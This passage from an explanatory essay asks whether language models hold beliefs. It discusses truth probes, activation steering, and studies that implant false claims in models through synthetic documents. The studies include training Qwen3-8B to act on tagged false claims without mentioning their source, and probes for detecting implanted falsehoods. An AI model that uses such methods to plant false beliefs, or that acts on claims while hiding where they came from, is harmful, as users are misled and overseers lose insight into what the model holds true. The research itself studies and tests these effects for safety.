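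Slocum and colleagues then looked for any direction that could separate the implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained stricter probes on these and on 20 subjects they had left alone. They trained each probe on 59 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed three of the five about events before the model's original training data ended, and all of those about later events.

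The model may still believe the claims that the stricter probes identified. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probes detected a trace of this. But one probe also relied on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have represented some claims more like suppositions.

Training on the false documents changed the state, although the temperature at which people bake cakes stayed the same. So the state tracked the documents rather than the actual temperature. It may still be about cakes and not only about texts, since a person fooled by forged cookbooks would have a false belief about cakes. The state is a good candidate for misrepresentation because the model relies on the false claim in its advice just as it relies on true ones.

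*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* objects that to check whether a model has adopted an implanted belief, researchers have to use the same methods as for any other belief. They therefore can't use implanted beliefs as known cases to test those methods. They know what the training documents said, but not whether the model believes it or is playing the part of someone who does.

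The results also don't always show clear belief or disbelief. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that researchers can easily check. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports similarly mixed results for how a new false claim affects a model's other beliefs. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the claim changed related beliefs, as it should, but also changed unrelated ones. A model with 8 billion kept the unrelated beliefs more reliably, but didn't always adjust the related ones.

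Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the effect of this training without a new training run for every claim. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document's claim in a special tag in the prompt. They then put new claims in the tag and measured how often the model acted on a claim without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. They use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes the claim.

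To look for hidden disbelief, researchers translated activations from the model's middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were common when the original model processed a false claim in the tag, but in the trained model they were about as rare as they were for true claims. This is evidence that the trained model wasn't privately rejecting the claims. It is weaker evidence that the model wasn't merely supposing they were true, because someone absorbed in a hypothetical doesn't keep thinking that it is false.

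Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for acting on a claim without mentioning the tag. The measured rate of belief rose further, but they trust that result less because they trained the model on much the same thing they were measuring. A developer who rewarded a model for good results on a truth probe would face the same problem.

### What each result would show about Toronto

Suppose again that a model has just processed "Toronto is in Canada". Different results would support different claims about it:

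| Result | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| A probe that is reliable on other city sentences scores this one as true. | The activation contains information about whether the sentence is true. |
| Pushing the state towards "false" changes the model's answers about Toronto, and random changes of the same size don't. | The model uses this information. |
| The state combines with other information, responds to evidence, and works differently when the model is only supposing. | The state plays a belief-like role. |
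| The state follows where Toronto is, not what people think or expect to hear, when these differ. | The content is that Toronto is in Canada. |

Researchers have already found the first result in several models. The evidence is the probe's accuracy across many sentences, because random guessing would get the Toronto sentence right half the time.

To test the second claim, researchers have to change the model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true and altered the activations along a truth direction to see whether the answer got worse. A change in the answer would show that the model uses the state to label statements. Asking which currency a visitor to Toronto needs would be more informative. If the model answers "US dollars" after the intervention, the state affects more than labelling. If it answers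 "Canadian dollars", it may still use the state, since it may have a second record of where Toronto is.

The third claim needs several tests. The state should give matching readings for "Canada contains Toronto" and "Toronto is not in the United States". It should stay the same when a user merely insists that Toronto is American, but change if the model finds reliable reports of a treaty that moved the border. Researchers should also ask the model to suppose that Toronto is in the United States. If this flips the reading, the direction marks what is true in the current context, which may be imaginary. The belief would then depend partly on whatever else in the model separates suppositions from reality, as in Steele and colleagues' experiments.

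Dies and colleagues found the most stable and coherent readings for sentences about cities. But an average across those sentences doesn't show that this particular belief is stable, because most models had some beliefs about cities that were much more fragile than the rest.

The fourth claim is the hardest to support with the Toronto sentence, because truth, popular opinion and what users expect to hear all agree about it. Researchers therefore have to separate these three using other statements, such as "Bats are blind", and assume that the model treats the Toronto sentence in the same way. Uniformity would justify this assumption. If the model used one state for animals and another for cities, a result about bats would tell us little about Toronto. Toronto's familiarity could also matter, because *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* reports that statements about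 unfamiliar, invented things disturbed the boundary between true and false more than well-known fiction did.

Researchers could test this more directly with an implanted fact, by training a copy of the model on documents in which the two governments have secretly moved the border and almost nobody knows. If the model's internal state then marks "Toronto is in Canada" as false, while the model still answers that most people think Toronto is in Canada, that state doesn't represent popular opinion.

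Researchers could test whether the state just follows whatever the documents repeat by training another copy on documents that keep mentioning the move as a false rumour. The state should stay where it was, but it may not, because models can fail to learn negations. The forum post *Negation neglect* discusses this failure. One reader concludes from the post that implanting beliefs with synthetic documents works for somewhat surprising reasons, and so is less robust than it seemed.

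These tests concern what it means for the state to mark something as true. Researchers would still have to find the part of the activation that specifies Toronto and Canada. They could replace the part for Toronto with the corresponding part from a sentence about Chicago, then check whether the model's answers are now about Chicago. If all of this worked, the evidence would favour "Toronto is in Canada" over every rival interpretation they had tested. But a model on Twin Earth could have identical activations and pass the same tests, and its belief would be about a different city.
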